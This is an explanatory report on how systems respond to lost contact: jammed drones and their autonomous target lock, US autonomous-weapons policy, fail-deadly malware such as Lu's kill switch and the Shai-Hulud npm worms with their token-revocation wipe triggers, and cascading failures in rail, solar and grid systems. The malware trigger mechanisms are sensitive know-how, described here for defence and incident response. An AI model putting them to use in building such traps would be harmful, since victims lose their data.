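A jammer drowns out the pilot's commands by transmitting on the same frequencies. Radio power falls with the square of distance, so a jammer beside the target has more effect as the drone gets closer. Suppose the jammer and the pilot's transmitter are equally powerful and 10 km apart. Halfway between them, the drone receives both at the same strength. When it is 500 metres from the jammer and 9,500 metres from the pilot, the jammer's signal is stronger by a factor of:

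(9,500 ÷ 500)² = 361

Real antennas and terrain would change that figure, and a good link can tolerate some interference. But the link is most likely to fail near the end of the flight, when a drone that needs steering depends on it most. Hills and buildings make failure more likely by blocking the pilot's signal as the drone descends.

If jamming breaks the link before impact in 70% of attacks, a drone that needs its pilot throughout can succeed in at most 30%. The limit rises to 86% for a drone that can finish 80% of the interrupted attacks by itself.

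Instead of relying on autonomy, some drones trail a fibre-optic cable, which a radio jammer can't affect, so the pilot stays in control until impact. The cable adds weight, limits the range and can snag.

Besides helping drones cope with jamming, autonomous functions let one operator handle more of them, said Mykyta Rozhkov of the Ukrainian company Frontline Robotics, according to 24 Канал's *Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок* (2026), a Ukrainian news report. That would matter to an army with fewer soldiers than its enemy even if the links never failed.

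### Finishing an attack and choosing a new target

With target lock, an operator finds a target on the video feed and marks it. Software on the drone then tracks it from frame to frame and corrects the flight path until impact. If the link breaks after the operator has marked a tank, the drone keeps tracking the tank and flying toward it.

A drone could also lose its link before anyone has marked a target, then search the area with image-recognition software and attack whatever looks like a tank. This is escalation, because the drone chooses the target, a decision that was the operator's to make while the link worked.

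Even with target lock, more can go wrong the longer a drone still has to fly when its link fails. At 100 km/h, it covers the last 500 metres in 18 seconds, so the operator's decision is about as recent as a gunner's when a shell lands. From 5 km away, it needs three minutes. In that time a bus could pull up beside a targeted tank, and nobody could call the drone back.

Some cases fall in between. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of a brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a particular tank formation that a reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. The drones could search for them one by one, but software would have to decide which tanks in the area had belonged to the formation. A similar problem arises if smoke breaks a drone's lock and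 the software picks up a vehicle of the same type when the smoke clears.

A person may also choose the area and leave the drone to choose the target. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) describes a Swedish drone that relied on a human-drawn map to pick and strike its target. Such a map limits where a mistake can happen, but the drone can still misidentify a target within that area.

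The American company Anduril makes a drone called the Altius that can carry out a whole mission by itself. Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must still approve each attack, according to Just Security. This kind of approval has to travel over the link, so the designers also have to decide what the drone does when jamming blocks it.

Some weapons have never needed a link to choose a target. Israel's Harpy, which dates from the early 1990s, searches for enemy radar transmissions and attacks their source. Radars are much easier for a machine to recognise than most targets because they transmit signals.

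### What drones have done in Ukraine

Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who is now an analyst in Ukraine's 413th regiment of unmanned systems, told Business Insider that a significant share of modern Ukrainian drones had target lock, 24 Канал reported in August 2026. One is Perennial Autonomy's Hornet, which communicates with its operator through a Starlink satellite terminal. Even without jamming, it can lose the signal when it turns sharply or dives steeply, and the lock then lets it finish the attack. Zhluktenko stressed that the operator still chose the target.

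Ukraine had used similar technology in June 2025 in Operation Spiderweb, when drones hidden in trucks attacked air bases deep inside Russia. According to 24 Канал, drones that lost their signal followed programmed routes and struck their assigned targets automatically. Just Security describes a larger role for the software. Operators selected the final groups of targets on their screens, but the drones could use onboard vision to identify and prioritise targets within those groups. In both accounts, people made the main choice of targets.

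The evidence about Russia is older and less direct. Ukrainian intelligence described the V2U, which Russia deployed in February 2025, as an autonomous loitering munition, a weapon that can circle an area before it attacks. Just Security says it can operate where jamming blocks radio control, and can reportedly find, select and attack targets without an operator. If so, it does more than finish an attack that an operator began. But the claim comes from Ukraine, which is at war with Russia, and concerns what the weapon can do, which is easier to establish from captured equipment than what it did on a particular flight.

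| System | What it reportedly does without a link | Basis for the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Hornet | Finishes an attack on a marked target | An analyst in a Ukrainian drone regiment |
| Spiderweb drones | Followed set routes and struck assigned targets | Press accounts of the June 2025 operation |
| V2U | Selects and attacks targets | Ukrainian intelligence and later reports |
| TFL-1, a module from The Fourth Law | Finishes an attack on a marked target | A description of the product |
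| LITAVR, a drone from F-Drones | Follows a chosen target to impact | A description of the product |

None of these accounts says how many attacks drones completed after losing contact, so they can't be used to calculate a success rate. Ukraine's defence ministry has reported technology that automates up to 95% of the process of intercepting enemy drones, so that the operator only has to pick the target. That figure doesn't show how many interceptions succeed or whether any took place without a link.

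The same caution applies to product announcements. As of August 2026, the European company Alta Ares and the Ukrainian manufacturer General Cherry had agreed to put Pixel Lock software on an interceptor drone, but they still had to integrate and test it.

Outsiders find such attacks hard to classify, as a dispute over an earlier war shows. A 2021 report to the UN Security Council described the possible use in Libya of the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone, against supply convoys and retreating forces. The drones reportedly had no data connection to an operator, and some analysts concluded that they were fully autonomous. The manufacturer, STM, disputed this. The missing connection doesn't prove autonomy, because an operator might have chosen the targets before the link ended. An investigator would need to know when the link failed, whether anyone had marked a target by then and what the drone hit.

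### What American policy requires

The main American policy on such weapons is Directive 3000.09. Its first version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), set a rule on lost links for semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. Designers had to ensure that such weapons on uncrewed platforms would not select and attack new targets "in the event of degraded or lost communications". Target lock was still acceptable, because a person had already chosen the target.

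The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced the earlier text, does not include that sentence. Both versions cover how a weapon should be designed to respond when it can't complete an attack within its limits, but the 2023 version includes more kinds of limit.

| Subject | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| New targets after a lost link | Semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms must not select them | No equivalent sentence |
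| Limits on an attack | Time | Time, area, and other environmental and operational constraints |
| A weapon that can't keep within those limits | Ends the attack or seeks operator input | Ends the attack or obtains operator input |
| Cyber capabilities | Excluded | Excluded |

The rule on ending an attack only partly replaces the missing sentence. A jammed drone can't get operator input, so it has to end the attack if it is about to leave its permitted area. But losing the link doesn't by itself trigger the rule if the drone is still within all its limits.

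Other parts of the 2023 text close much of the gap. A weapon that attacks targets an operator chooses while the link works, but picks its own once the link fails, has an autonomous mode. Three senior officials must generally approve such a weapon before formal development and again before the military fields it. Some defensive and non-lethal uses are exempt, and the deputy secretary can waive the review if the military need is urgent.

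The 2012 rule also allowed exceptions, since senior officials could approve a design that fell outside it or request a waiver. The practical change may therefore be small. The 2012 directive covered the lost-link case explicitly, while an engineer using the 2023 version has to work it out from the definitions and approval rules.

Jamming may be a greater problem for weapons that choose their own targets under supervision. The Department of Defense defines these as weapons designed so that an operator can step in and stop an attack. For a gun on a crewed ship, the operator may be a few metres away. The 2023 version of the department's directive also exempts supervised weapons from senior review when they defend deployed uncrewed vehicles against equipment such as drones. The operators of these weapons may depend on a radio link, and if an enemy jams it, they can no longer supervise the weapons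 in any useful sense.

The directive includes jamming and degraded communications in its definition of failure, but it doesn't treat every failure as a reason to hold fire. It says that minimising failures means reducing the risk of unintended attacks to an acceptable level while still completing the mission, not reducing risk as far as possible by "never engaging targets".

When it announced the 2023 version, the Department of Defense cited changes in the department and the world over the previous decade, and a requirement to reissue directives periodically. These reasons don't explain why any particular sentence was removed. Human Rights Watch (2023) judged that the new version revised the old policy without radically changing it, and called the new version an inadequate response to the risks.

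Both versions of the directive exclude cyber capabilities, mines and unarmed platforms. The directive therefore doesn't cover a program that attacks a network or destroys data when it loses contact, however much damage it might do.

The policy is also under revision. On 5 June 2026, Donald Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and then review it every year. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* put the deadline in early September, and in late July Just Security described the update as pending. No new text appears to have been publicly reported by early December, though the Pentagon could have completed one without announcing it.

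In a letter of 12 June, Senator Ruben Gallego questioned the speed of the Pentagon's rewrite of its autonomous weapons policy. He warned that an accident involving allied troops or civilians could lead the United States to lose access to foreign bases, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). An enemy would then have a reason to manipulate a hastily fielded weapon into causing such an accident. If the weapon changes its behaviour when it loses contact, jamming its link might be enough to start the manipulation.

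The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill for fiscal year 2027 would require human supervision, a way to intervene or end an attack, and fail-safe mechanisms for manual control, according to the Arms Control Association. It would also set up a record of failures and near misses. The House committee's version was less specific and left more to the Pentagon. Even under the Senate version, the Pentagon would have to decide how the requirements apply under jamming, because manual control is of little use when an operator's commands can't reach the weapon.

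### Withdrawing permission quickly and restoring it slowly

Rules about lost links usually cover the moment when contact fails, but Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher, looked at what happens when contact returns. In an August 2026 article for the Modern War Institute, part of the US Military Academy at West Point, he described a loitering munition operating within limits a commander has approved. Its link drops, its satellite navigation becomes unreliable and smoke obscures its view, so its software correctly withdraws permission to attack.

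The link may return briefly, or the target track may steady for a few seconds. If the software restores full permission as soon as one reading improves, the weapon could attack because of a momentary improvement, and an enemy who controls the jammer could choose when that happens.

Oktenli proposes that weapons "Contract immediately, but recover deliberately". This is hysteresis applied to the use of force. A weapon loses permission to use force as soon as its link is jammed, and regains it only after steady evidence that the link is clear. Suppose an enemy jams the link for two seconds in every ten. A weapon that needed one clear second would lose and regain permission six times a minute. One that needed 30 seconds of steady evidence would not regain permission until the pulses stopped.

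He wants designers to state in advance what evidence each action requires, such as a reliable position or a steady target track. If a weapon lost any required item, its permission to take that action would end at once. Restoring the permission would take longer-lasting evidence, confirmation from an independent source or a new instruction from the operator. He doesn't propose one waiting time for every weapon, because a short-range defence system facing a mass attack may need its permission back much sooner than a loitering munition near civilians.

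The restored permission would also apply only to the circumstances that justified it, so it would lapse if the target track or the software changed before the weapon fired. Testers would try to defeat the recovery rule with pulsed jamming and false signals, and record which actions the weapon was allowed to take at each moment. Oktenli says existing Pentagon test procedures already call for electronic attacks and degraded conditions, but don't make that record a standard measurement.

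One objection is that an enemy could protect targets by jamming continuously around them, because weapons would lose permission to attack when they reached the area. Oktenli replies that leaving the permission in place wouldn't defeat the jamming, because the weapon would still be acting on bad evidence. A weapon that couldn't attack could still be allowed, for example, to navigate, follow a target, relay data or return to a set area. Designers could also let it attack certain kinds of target if several independent onboard sensors agreed.

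This reply is only partly convincing. A drone that can watch a command post but not attack it may help another weapon attack it, but the jammer has still protected the post for a while. Slow recovery also means the enemy needs less jamming to protect the post. In the example above, jamming for only a fifth of the time prevents attacks all the time. This is a practical problem because, as Oktenli notes, intermittent jamming can be cheaper and harder to locate than continuous jamming.

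A jammed drone need not abandon every attack. Oktenli argues that a weapon should lose only the permissions whose supporting evidence has failed. If an operator has marked a tank and the drone's camera still has a steady lock on it, jamming the radio does not remove the evidence that it is the right tank. Rules set before launch could let that drone finish its attack while stopping another drone from starting a new one. The rules would have to be stricter if the attack required an operator to keep supervising it, as an attack near a hospital might.

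Oktenli reports no trials of the rule. Testers could run the same jamming patterns against it and against immediate recovery, then count the mistaken attacks each allowed and the valid ones each prevented. The balance would probably differ between a defensive gun and a loitering munition, which supports his decision not to set one number for all weapons.

### Where the UN talks stand

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. The United Nations had hoped to reach a binding agreement by 2026. *Regulating ‘Killer Robots’* (Travers, 2026) described the meeting in Geneva from 16 to 20 November as a chance to consider what such an agreement might be based on.

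The treaty's 128 member states could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban, according to Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026). Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes this to opposition from the United States and Russia. The states agreed to hold more talks, but CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the agreement left open whether any future measures would be legally binding.

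The talks have therefore produced no binding rule on what an autonomous weapon may do after it loses contact. The existing law of war, including the duty to distinguish between civilians and combatants, still applies to a jammed weapon. The people who launch it have to plan how to meet that duty before launch, because they may be unable to correct a mistake later.

The wording of any future ban would determine whether it covered what weapons do after losing contact. A ban on every weapon that can select its own targets would include a drone that does so only when jammed. If the ban covered only weapons intended to operate without human control, a government could argue that its drone normally has an operator and that the autonomous mode is only a backup. Just Security identifies disagreement over how to define lethal autonomous weapons as one reason for the slow progress in Geneva.

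## What happens when malicious software is set to destroy data on losing access?

Attackers who break into a computer usually lose control of it once the victim notices and shuts them out. Some set their software to destroy data or lock people out when that happens, which makes the software fail-deadly.

### The developer whose code locked out a company

Davis Lu was a software developer at a company in Ohio from 2007 to 2019. Cleveland.com identified the company as the power management firm Eaton, according to The Hacker News' *Kill-Switch Malware* (2025). A reorganisation in 2018 reduced Lu's responsibilities and system access. The U.S. Department of Justice says Lu then began to sabotage the company with code that crashed servers and deleted colleagues' profiles. Lu also wrote a "kill switch" that would lock out every user if Lu's name disappeared from the company's account directory.

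Lu, a developer at an Ohio firm, deployed malware that worked as a dead man's switch, since nobody had to press anything to set it off. It went off on 9 September 2019, when the firm put Lu on leave and asked for its laptop back. It locked out thousands of users around the world, according to a Justice Department statement quoted in Security Affairs' *Former developer jailed after deploying kill-switch malware at Ohio firm*. A court convicted Lu in March 2025 and later imposed a four-year prison sentence.

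The code did what Lu wanted, but it checked only whether his account existed, so an administrator who removed the account by mistake would probably have locked everyone out too. The code also could not have protected Lu's job unless his managers knew about it.

### A worm with two channels

npm is the main public registry of JavaScript packages, the ready-made components that programmers use to build software. Its owner, GitHub, also runs a widely used site for storing and sharing code. Both services let a program act for a user if it presents a token, a credential that the user can later revoke.

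Shai-Hulud, a worm that steals such tokens, first spread through npm in September 2025. A more destructive version appeared on 24 November. It infected 796 packages with a combined total of more than 20 million downloads a week, according to Datadog Security Labs' *The Shai-Hulud 2.0 npm worm* (2025).

When someone installed an infected package, the worm searched the computer for credentials and published them in a new public repository, or code store, on the victim's GitHub account. If it found an npm token, it spread by inserting itself into as many as 100 of the victim's packages and publishing new versions of them.

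If the worm found no working GitHub token on the computer, it searched GitHub for tokens stolen from earlier victims and used one of those. If that failed and the computer had no npm token either, the worm tried to erase the user's files. It also overwrote the data, which made recovery nearly impossible on Mac and Linux machines, according to GitLab (2025), a competitor of GitHub.

Researchers disagreed about when the worm would destroy data. GitLab said it monitored both channels continuously and would destroy the data as soon as it lost them. Datadog said it would do this as a last resort, on computers where it could neither send out data nor spread. The code that the two companies published fits Datadog's description better, because it runs the checks once and has no timer to repeat them, although code that neither company published might have repeated them.

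GitLab interpreted the worm as set to destroy every infected user's data if someone removed its access. If Datadog's interpretation is right, the users most at risk were those whose computers had no tokens to steal when the worm arrived, and they could not have prevented the wipe by leaving the worm alone.

On either reading, an ordinary network fault could have triggered the wipe by mistake. A laptop that goes offline loses GitHub and npm together, just as it would in a takedown. If the worm kept monitoring and treated any failed connection as lost access, it might have wiped a laptop that was offline for a few minutes in a railway tunnel. If it checked only at installation, the computer must have been online shortly before. But a GitHub outage, or a company firewall that allowed npm and blocked GitHub, could still have led to a wipe on a machine without an npm token.

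### GitLab's warning about a mass takedown

On the day the new version appeared, GitLab warned that a takedown could make thousands of infected machines destroy data at once. GitHub might cause this by deleting the worm's repositories in bulk, or npm by revoking the stolen tokens. Each machine checked its own access, but all relied on the same two services, so one action by either company could affect them all.

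According to GitLab, the malware destroyed data only when a machine lost access to both GitHub and npm, so cutting off one would not have triggered this on every machine. But a machine without an npm token relied on GitHub alone. Deleting the repositories would also have removed the borrowed tokens that kept the malware from destroying the data of later victims who had no tokens of their own.

Judging by the published code, revoking npm tokens looks less dangerous. The worm's last step before erasing files is to check whether it has found an npm token. If it has, it tries to spread instead, apparently even if npm then rejects the token.

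The platforms do not seem to have triggered a mass wipe. Datadog saw no newly infected packages after 6 p.m. UTC on 24 November and thought npm might have intervened. Most of the infected packages soon disappeared from the registry, which prevented new infections without cutting off machines that already had the worm.

*Shai-Hulud 2.0 Aftermath*, an early December study by the security company Wiz, found that more than 60% of the leaked npm tokens still worked. The worm was also still active, with over 200 new repositories of stolen data appearing in about 12 hours on 1 December.

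GitHub's *npm classic tokens revoked, session-based auth and CLI token management now available* (2025) announced that npm had revoked all its "classic" tokens, an older type, on 9 December. GitHub's *npm security update* (2025), published on 5 November, had already scheduled the revocation for 19 November, so it was not an emergency response to the worm.

The December revocation was still close to what GitLab had feared, and no mass erasure of machines appears to have been reported afterwards. This is only weak evidence that a takedown in November would have been safe, because Wiz's *Snipping the Long Tail of Shai-Hulud 2.0* dates the main containment to late November. Many infected machines may have been clean or gone by the time the tokens stopped working.

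### Whether the worm destroyed anything

The best evidence that the worm wiped data comes from Microsoft. Its security software for containers, the isolated environments in which many programs run, raised an alert about suspicious use of a file-overwriting tool. Microsoft said the alert "identified the data destruction activity" of the November campaign. It did not say how many machines the worm wiped or whether anyone lost important files.

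MITRE ATT&CK's *Shai-Hulud* (2026), an entry in a public catalogue of attackers' methods, also lists data destruction. It draws on security companies' reports, so it adds little independent confirmation.

The losses may have been small even where the wipe ran. Wiz estimated that only 23% of infections were on developers' own machines. Many of the others were on automated build systems, which companies often set up for a single job and then discard.

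Trigger.dev, a software company, described an infection that did not end in a wipe. One of its engineers installed an infected package on 24 November. Over about the next 17 hours, the attacker repeatedly copied the company's code, then spent ten minutes overwriting 199 branches, or parallel versions of the code. Trigger.dev removed the engineer's account from its GitHub organisation about four minutes after noticing, and the attack stopped. The engineer later retrieved files from the laptop.

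Trigger.dev thought a person might have done this damage by hand, since it knew of no other victim with the same pattern. The incident is therefore poor evidence about the worm's automatic wipe. It does show the value of spare copies, because the company restored every branch within seven hours using GitHub's activity records, public copies of the code and old versions on its developers' computers.

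### A successor that waited for a refusal

On 11 May 2026 a group called TeamPCP released a new version, Mini Shai-Hulud, which spread through about 170 packages. It installed a monitoring program that used the victim's stolen GitHub token to contact GitHub every 60 seconds. According to Snyk's *TanStack npm packages compromised* (2026), the program would erase the user's files if GitHub replied that the token was no longer valid. Infinum's *When Revoking a Token Wipes a Machine*, a software company's account of its response, says the program kept checking for 24 hours. A victim who revoked the token would have had an average of 30 seconds, and at most about a minute, before the wipe began.

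The worm also left a message warning that revoking the token would wipe its owner's computer. Kurmi (2026), in *TeamPCP's Mini Shai-Hulud Is Back*, found the message in the description of a newly created npm token, where the victim would see it when reviewing tokens. Infinum found it attached to stolen data on GitHub. Most accounts say the program watched the GitHub token, but a victim who saw the message beside an npm token would have had good reason not to revoke either, which would let the attackers keep using both.

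Responders called this a dead man's switch, but a refusal from GitHub triggered it, not lost contact. Marinho (2026), in *Don't Revoke That Token Yet*, studied an August 2026 worm with the same kind of monitor and explained that disconnecting a computer from the network does not trigger the response, because the computer receives no refusal. If the May version handled failed connections the same way, an ordinary outage would not have erased anyone's files.

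If the monitor treated all refusals alike, as Marinho's description suggests, it could also have been triggered falsely when a token expired or when GitHub temporarily rejected requests from a program that had sent too many. A company web filter that blocks GitHub by returning its own refusal might have had the same effect, so disconnecting the machine completely is safer than using such a filter.

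| | Lu's code | November 2025 worm | May 2026 worm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Lu's name missing from the company directory | No usable access to GitHub or npm | GitHub refusing the stolen token |
| Likely effect of a network outage | Unclear | Could erase files by mistake | None while the machine is offline |
| Known harm from the trigger | Thousands of users affected by a lockout | Some data destruction, extent unknown | No confirmed wipe publicly reported |

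npm did carry out a mass revocation after the May attack. VPNCentral's *npm resets bypass-2FA tokens after Mini Shai-Hulud supply chain attack* describes how, on 19 May, it cancelled every token that could publish packages without a second login check. These were not the GitHub tokens that the monitor watched, so cancelling them should not have set it off.

The Hacker News (2026) reported that in July GitHub released a version of npm that no longer runs packages' installation scripts unless the user allows it. Both worms relied on such scripts, but the August worm could also start when someone opened an infected project in certain code editors or AI coding tools.

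The threat may also become more varied. The May worm's source code became public a day after the attack, according to Akamai's *Mini Shai-Hulud*, so other attackers can adapt it. In the August version, the attacker could remotely change the instruction that the monitor would carry out after a refusal. Marinho could not tell whether the instruction would erase files, reinfect the machine or do nothing.

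### Revoking last

Companies normally revoke a stolen credential immediately. *Stories from the SOC* (Judd and Nahorney, 2025) still listed replacing all credentials as the first step in responding to the November worm, and Microsoft also recommended revoking them quickly. With the May worm, revoking a credential could have triggered the wipe.

Infinum first messaged its whole engineering team to explain how the trap worked and to tell everyone not to revoke tokens or stop suspicious programs until the company had checked their machines. It then used its device-management system to scan every computer at once for traces of the worm. This was faster than asking people to check for themselves, and it avoided the risk that someone would react on instinct.

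Infinum planned to disconnect any infected machine the scan found from the network and copy its entire disk. It would have replaced the credentials only after confirming that the trap could no longer go off. The scan found no infected machines, so the company never had to use this part of the plan.

Marinho recommended a similar order for the August worm: isolate the machine, preserve the evidence, remove the monitor, then revoke the tokens. Isolation stops the theft and keeps a refusal from reaching the monitor. Responders have to remove the monitor before the machine goes back online, because the token might no longer work at the monitor's next check. They also need to identify the infected machines before revoking any tokens, so that they can isolate them first.

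Taking these precautions gives the attacker more time. At Trigger.dev, the attacker started copying code about two hours after the infection. Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) reports that the software company replaced its stolen credentials on 11 May, the day of the attack, but missed one. Three days later, an attacker used that credential to copy the company's code. Grafana Labs then received a ransom demand and refused to pay.

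Whether to isolate a machine before revoking its credentials may also depend on the type of machine. Kurmi warned people not to revoke npm tokens before isolating and copying an infected machine, but advised replacing the secrets on automated build systems immediately. A temporary build machine usually holds few files whose loss would matter.

### How backups weaken the threat

A recent backup greatly reduces the damage an attacker can threaten. Suppose responders can't isolate an infected laptop straight away and need four hours to find and disarm the malware. If each hour of the attacker's continued access harms the company as much as losing ten hours of an employee's work, waiting does as much harm as losing 40 hours. If a wipe would destroy 80 hours of work, it makes sense to wait. But if the company backed up the laptop the previous night, a wipe would destroy at most a day's work, and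 revoking the token at once would do less harm than waiting.

The laptop would need a fresh installation in any case. Marinho advised rebuilding any machine on which the August worm had definitely run, because a list of known traces might be incomplete. A commenter in *Postmortem*, a Hacker News discussion of the May attack, made the same point about infected computers in general. Florescu, a programmer who maintains several open-source projects, wiped and reinstalled two laptops as a precaution after hearing that Shai-Hulud was spreading again. Someone prepared to do that would lose little more from the threatened wipe than recent work and evidence of the attack.

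The backup has to be out of the worm's reach. The worm may also wipe a drive that stays connected, and a service that syncs folders across devices may copy the deletions. No backup can undo the theft of credentials, so the victim still has to revoke them.

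## How do separate responses to lost contact become a cascade?

GitLab's warning about the November 2025 worm concerned thousands of computers that had little in common except their dependence on GitHub and npm. Machines not built to do harm can depend on each other's links in the same way. A train that stops when its radio fails is following a sound rule, but if every train in a country does so at once, rail service stops nationwide.

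A cascade is a failure in which one system's response causes others to fail or respond. It often starts when a single outage triggers responses in many machines at once. It can spread when machines that withdraw leave their work to others, or when a response cuts more links. It can outlast the original fault if machines keep repeating requests that an overloaded system can't answer.

### One outage, many machines

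German train drivers and control centres communicate over GSM-R, a digital radio network for railways. At about 6:30 on the morning of 8 October 2022, the network failed across northern Germany and trains stopped, because someone had cut two fibre-optic cables more than 400 km apart, in Berlin and Herne. Each cable was meant to be the other's backup. According to *Angriff auf die Kommunikationskabel der Deutschen Bahn in NRW* (2022), a report by the interior ministry of North Rhine-Westphalia, the rail company Deutsche Bahn gradually resumed service from about 9:30. The halt mainly affected Lower Saxony, Bremen, Hamburg and Schleswig-Holstein, but the cut at Herne also disrupted five stretches of line in the Ruhr.

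Germany's transport minister called the cable cutting "a targeted and malicious action", according to DW's *Deutsche Bahn says sabotage behind massive train disruption* (2022). Investigators later believed that two people looking for copper had cut the cables independently on the same night. If so, a cable and its backup failed for unrelated reasons, a coincidence that designers may dismiss as too unlikely to plan for.

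On 23 June 2026 train radio failed across Germany, this time because of a software fault. Landtag von Baden-Württemberg's *Bundesweite Einstellung des Schienenverkehrs durch eine GSM-R-Störung* (2026), a state parliament paper with answers from the transport ministry, reports that the fault occurred while technicians were replacing a network switch during planned maintenance. The fault produced no error message, so the backup system, though fully working, did not start automatically. Staff first ruled out a cyberattack, as their rules required, and switched to the backup by hand after about 90 minutes.

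Unlike a dead man's switch, which acts when a signal stops, the backup system in effect mistakenly treated the absence of an alarm as evidence that nothing was wrong. A backup that started when heartbeats stopped might have taken over sooner, though with some false triggers.

The outage began at about 9:30 p.m. Moulson and Decristofaro (2026), in *Trains across Germany halted for hours by communication system outage*, reported that Deutsche Bahn announced a step-by-step return to service shortly before 1 a.m. The state parliament's paper gives figures for the south-west, which covers Baden-Württemberg and parts of two neighbouring states. The averages below are calculated from its totals.

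| Trains | Number affected | Total delay | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suburban (S-Bahn) | 119 | 6,400 minutes | 54 minutes |
| Regional passenger | 357 | 7,197 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Freight | 137 | 13,714 minutes | 100 minutes |

The railway's rulebook requires staff to bring traffic to a controlled stop if all communication fails, and to hold passenger trains at suitable platforms. Staff did this, and the ministry knew of no harm to safety, so the response worked when judged one train at a time.

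A mass halt of this kind becomes a cascade when it disrupts something else. The halt alone is not a cascade, because no train caused another to stop. Freight trains stayed parked longer than passenger trains, and the members of parliament who requested the report said the outage disrupted freight logistics for several days.

Some local services were less affected. Albtal-Verkehrs-Gesellschaft, a regional operator, has its own radio network, and trains could largely keep running on the sections it covered. The company still lost or delayed 45 trips because its trains also use Deutsche Bahn's tracks, where they depended on the shared radio network.

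### The solar panels that all turn down together

Many Australian homes have solar panels connected to an inverter, the device that converts their output for household use and controls how much of it goes to the grid. SA Power Networks, which runs the local grid in South Australia, offers customers an export limit that changes with conditions. The limit varies between 1.5 and 10 kW per phase, according to the company's report on a trial of the scheme, *Flexible Exports for solar PV* (2023). Most homes have one phase. The company sends updates to the limit over the customer's internet connection.

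An inverter that stops receiving updates drops to a low default export limit, typically 1.5 kW per phase, because the grid may be congested. SA Power Networks' *Solar Flexible Exports* lists the reliability of the customer's internet connection as a factor in the limit, and gives the lowest limit as zero in some locations. For one house, the fallback is sensible because the house adds little to the problem if the local wires are overloaded, and the owner loses only a little income if they aren't, until the router reconnects.

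The result is different if a failure at an internet provider, or at the company's own server, silences many inverters together. Suppose 100,000 homes are each exporting 4 kW when they fall back to 1.5 kW. The grid loses:

100,000 × (4 − 1.5) kW = 250,000 kW = 250 MW

That is about the output of a medium-sized power station. How serious it would be depends on the grid. When supply suddenly drops below demand, the heavy spinning machines in power stations start to slow down, and the grid's frequency falls with them. The initial rate of the fall is:

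frequency × lost power ÷ (2 × energy stored in the spinning machines)

If a small 50 Hz grid with 6,000 megawatt-seconds of stored energy loses 250 MW of generation, its frequency initially falls by about 1 Hz per second, which is fast enough to threaten other equipment. In a grid with ten times as much stored energy, the frequency would fall a tenth as fast, and normal reserves would probably be enough.

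The inverters may cause a second sudden change in power when the connection returns. If all 100,000 receive a new limit at the same moment, exports rise by 250 MW at once, unless the designers have staggered the increase.

Both calculations assume a sunny day and inverters that all fall back within seconds of one another. An inverter that had already received a schedule of limits for the next few hours could keep following it, so a short outage might have no effect. But if all the schedules ended at the same time, a long outage would still cause a single large drop.

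The number of homes involved is growing. SA Power Networks' *Flexible Exports background* says that since 1 July 2023, South Australia has required all new exporting systems to accept remote changes to their limits. According to the trial report, 36% of customers chose the flexible limit during the trial and more than 85% did afterwards. Victoria has a related scheme, an emergency backstop for turning down rooftop solar. The Victorian Government's *Emergency backstop industry guide* says homes must be connected to the internet to take part.

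The trial's main findings concern customers, equipment and extra energy. For example, devices in South Australia had permission to export 10 kW or their full capacity 99.4% of the time. The findings don't include a test in which many inverters lost contact at once, so they can't show whether 250 MW is realistic. Australia's grid operator has studied a related problem, in which rooftop systems disconnect together after a voltage disturbance. That work is relevant to how the grid would cope with the loss, but not to how often a communication failure would cause it.

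### When withdrawal moves the load

A machine that stops working usually leaves work for others to do. When robotaxis stopped during a blackout in San Francisco, for instance, other drivers had to find a way round them.

Suppose ten identical servers share a website's traffic, each running at 85% of its capacity. A program checks them with heartbeats and stops sending traffic to any that don't answer. If one fails, the other nine run at 94%. If two fail, the remaining eight would have to run at 106%, which they can't do.

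Overloaded servers answer slowly, so one of the eight may miss its heartbeat deadline even though it isn't broken. The program then removes it, which raises the load on the other seven to 121%. Each removal makes the next more likely. Chandra and Toueg criticised Isis for removing healthy processes in the same way.

Electricity customers can produce a similar effect in reverse by suddenly withdrawing demand. On the evening of 10 July 2024, data centres in Northern Virginia, which has one of the world's largest concentrations of them, dropped about 1,500 MW of demand from the grid at once. A voltage disturbance triggered the drop, so the event is only an analogy for lost contact, but it is a well-documented case of separate owners' protective equipment acting together.

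Power Magazine traces the event to a lightning arrester that failed on a 230 kV line and caused a permanent fault. Automatic equipment tried several times to put the line back into service, which is the right response to a brief fault, such as one caused by lightning. Because this fault was permanent, each attempt caused another dip in voltage.

Data centres have batteries and generators that take over when the power supply is poor. At some, the control equipment also counted disturbances in the supply. One or two caused a brief switch to batteries, but a third within a minute moved the load to backup power until staff switched it back. Bauer (2025), in *Large Load Disturbance & Industry Efforts*, a presentation on the event, calls this the "3 strikes you're out" approach. It is similar to a drone's rule that contact is lost after a set number of missed heartbeats. The power line's equipment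 was repeatedly trying to restore supply, and the data centres' equipment counted those attempts toward the limit of three disturbances.

Grid planners had long prepared for the sudden loss of a large power station, but not for losing so much demand at once. NS Energy's *NERC on data centres and grid voltage disturbances* explains that losing demand raises frequency, because generators are producing more than customers use, and raises voltage, because less power is flowing through the lines. If either rose far enough, other equipment could disconnect to protect itself. That did not happen in July 2024, so the simultaneous response did not become a cascade, though it could have.

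PJM, the grid operator for the area, reported another loss of about 1,500 MW on 17 February 2025. The largest loss so far, about 3,000 MW according to Power Magazine, came on 22 July 2026. PJM brought the balance between supply and demand back within limits in nine minutes, and the standards allow 30. The chair of its operating committee, Emanuel Bernabeu, said that the grid's equipment had cleared the fault normally and that the data centres were "disconnecting too early".

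### What the grid authorities have asked for

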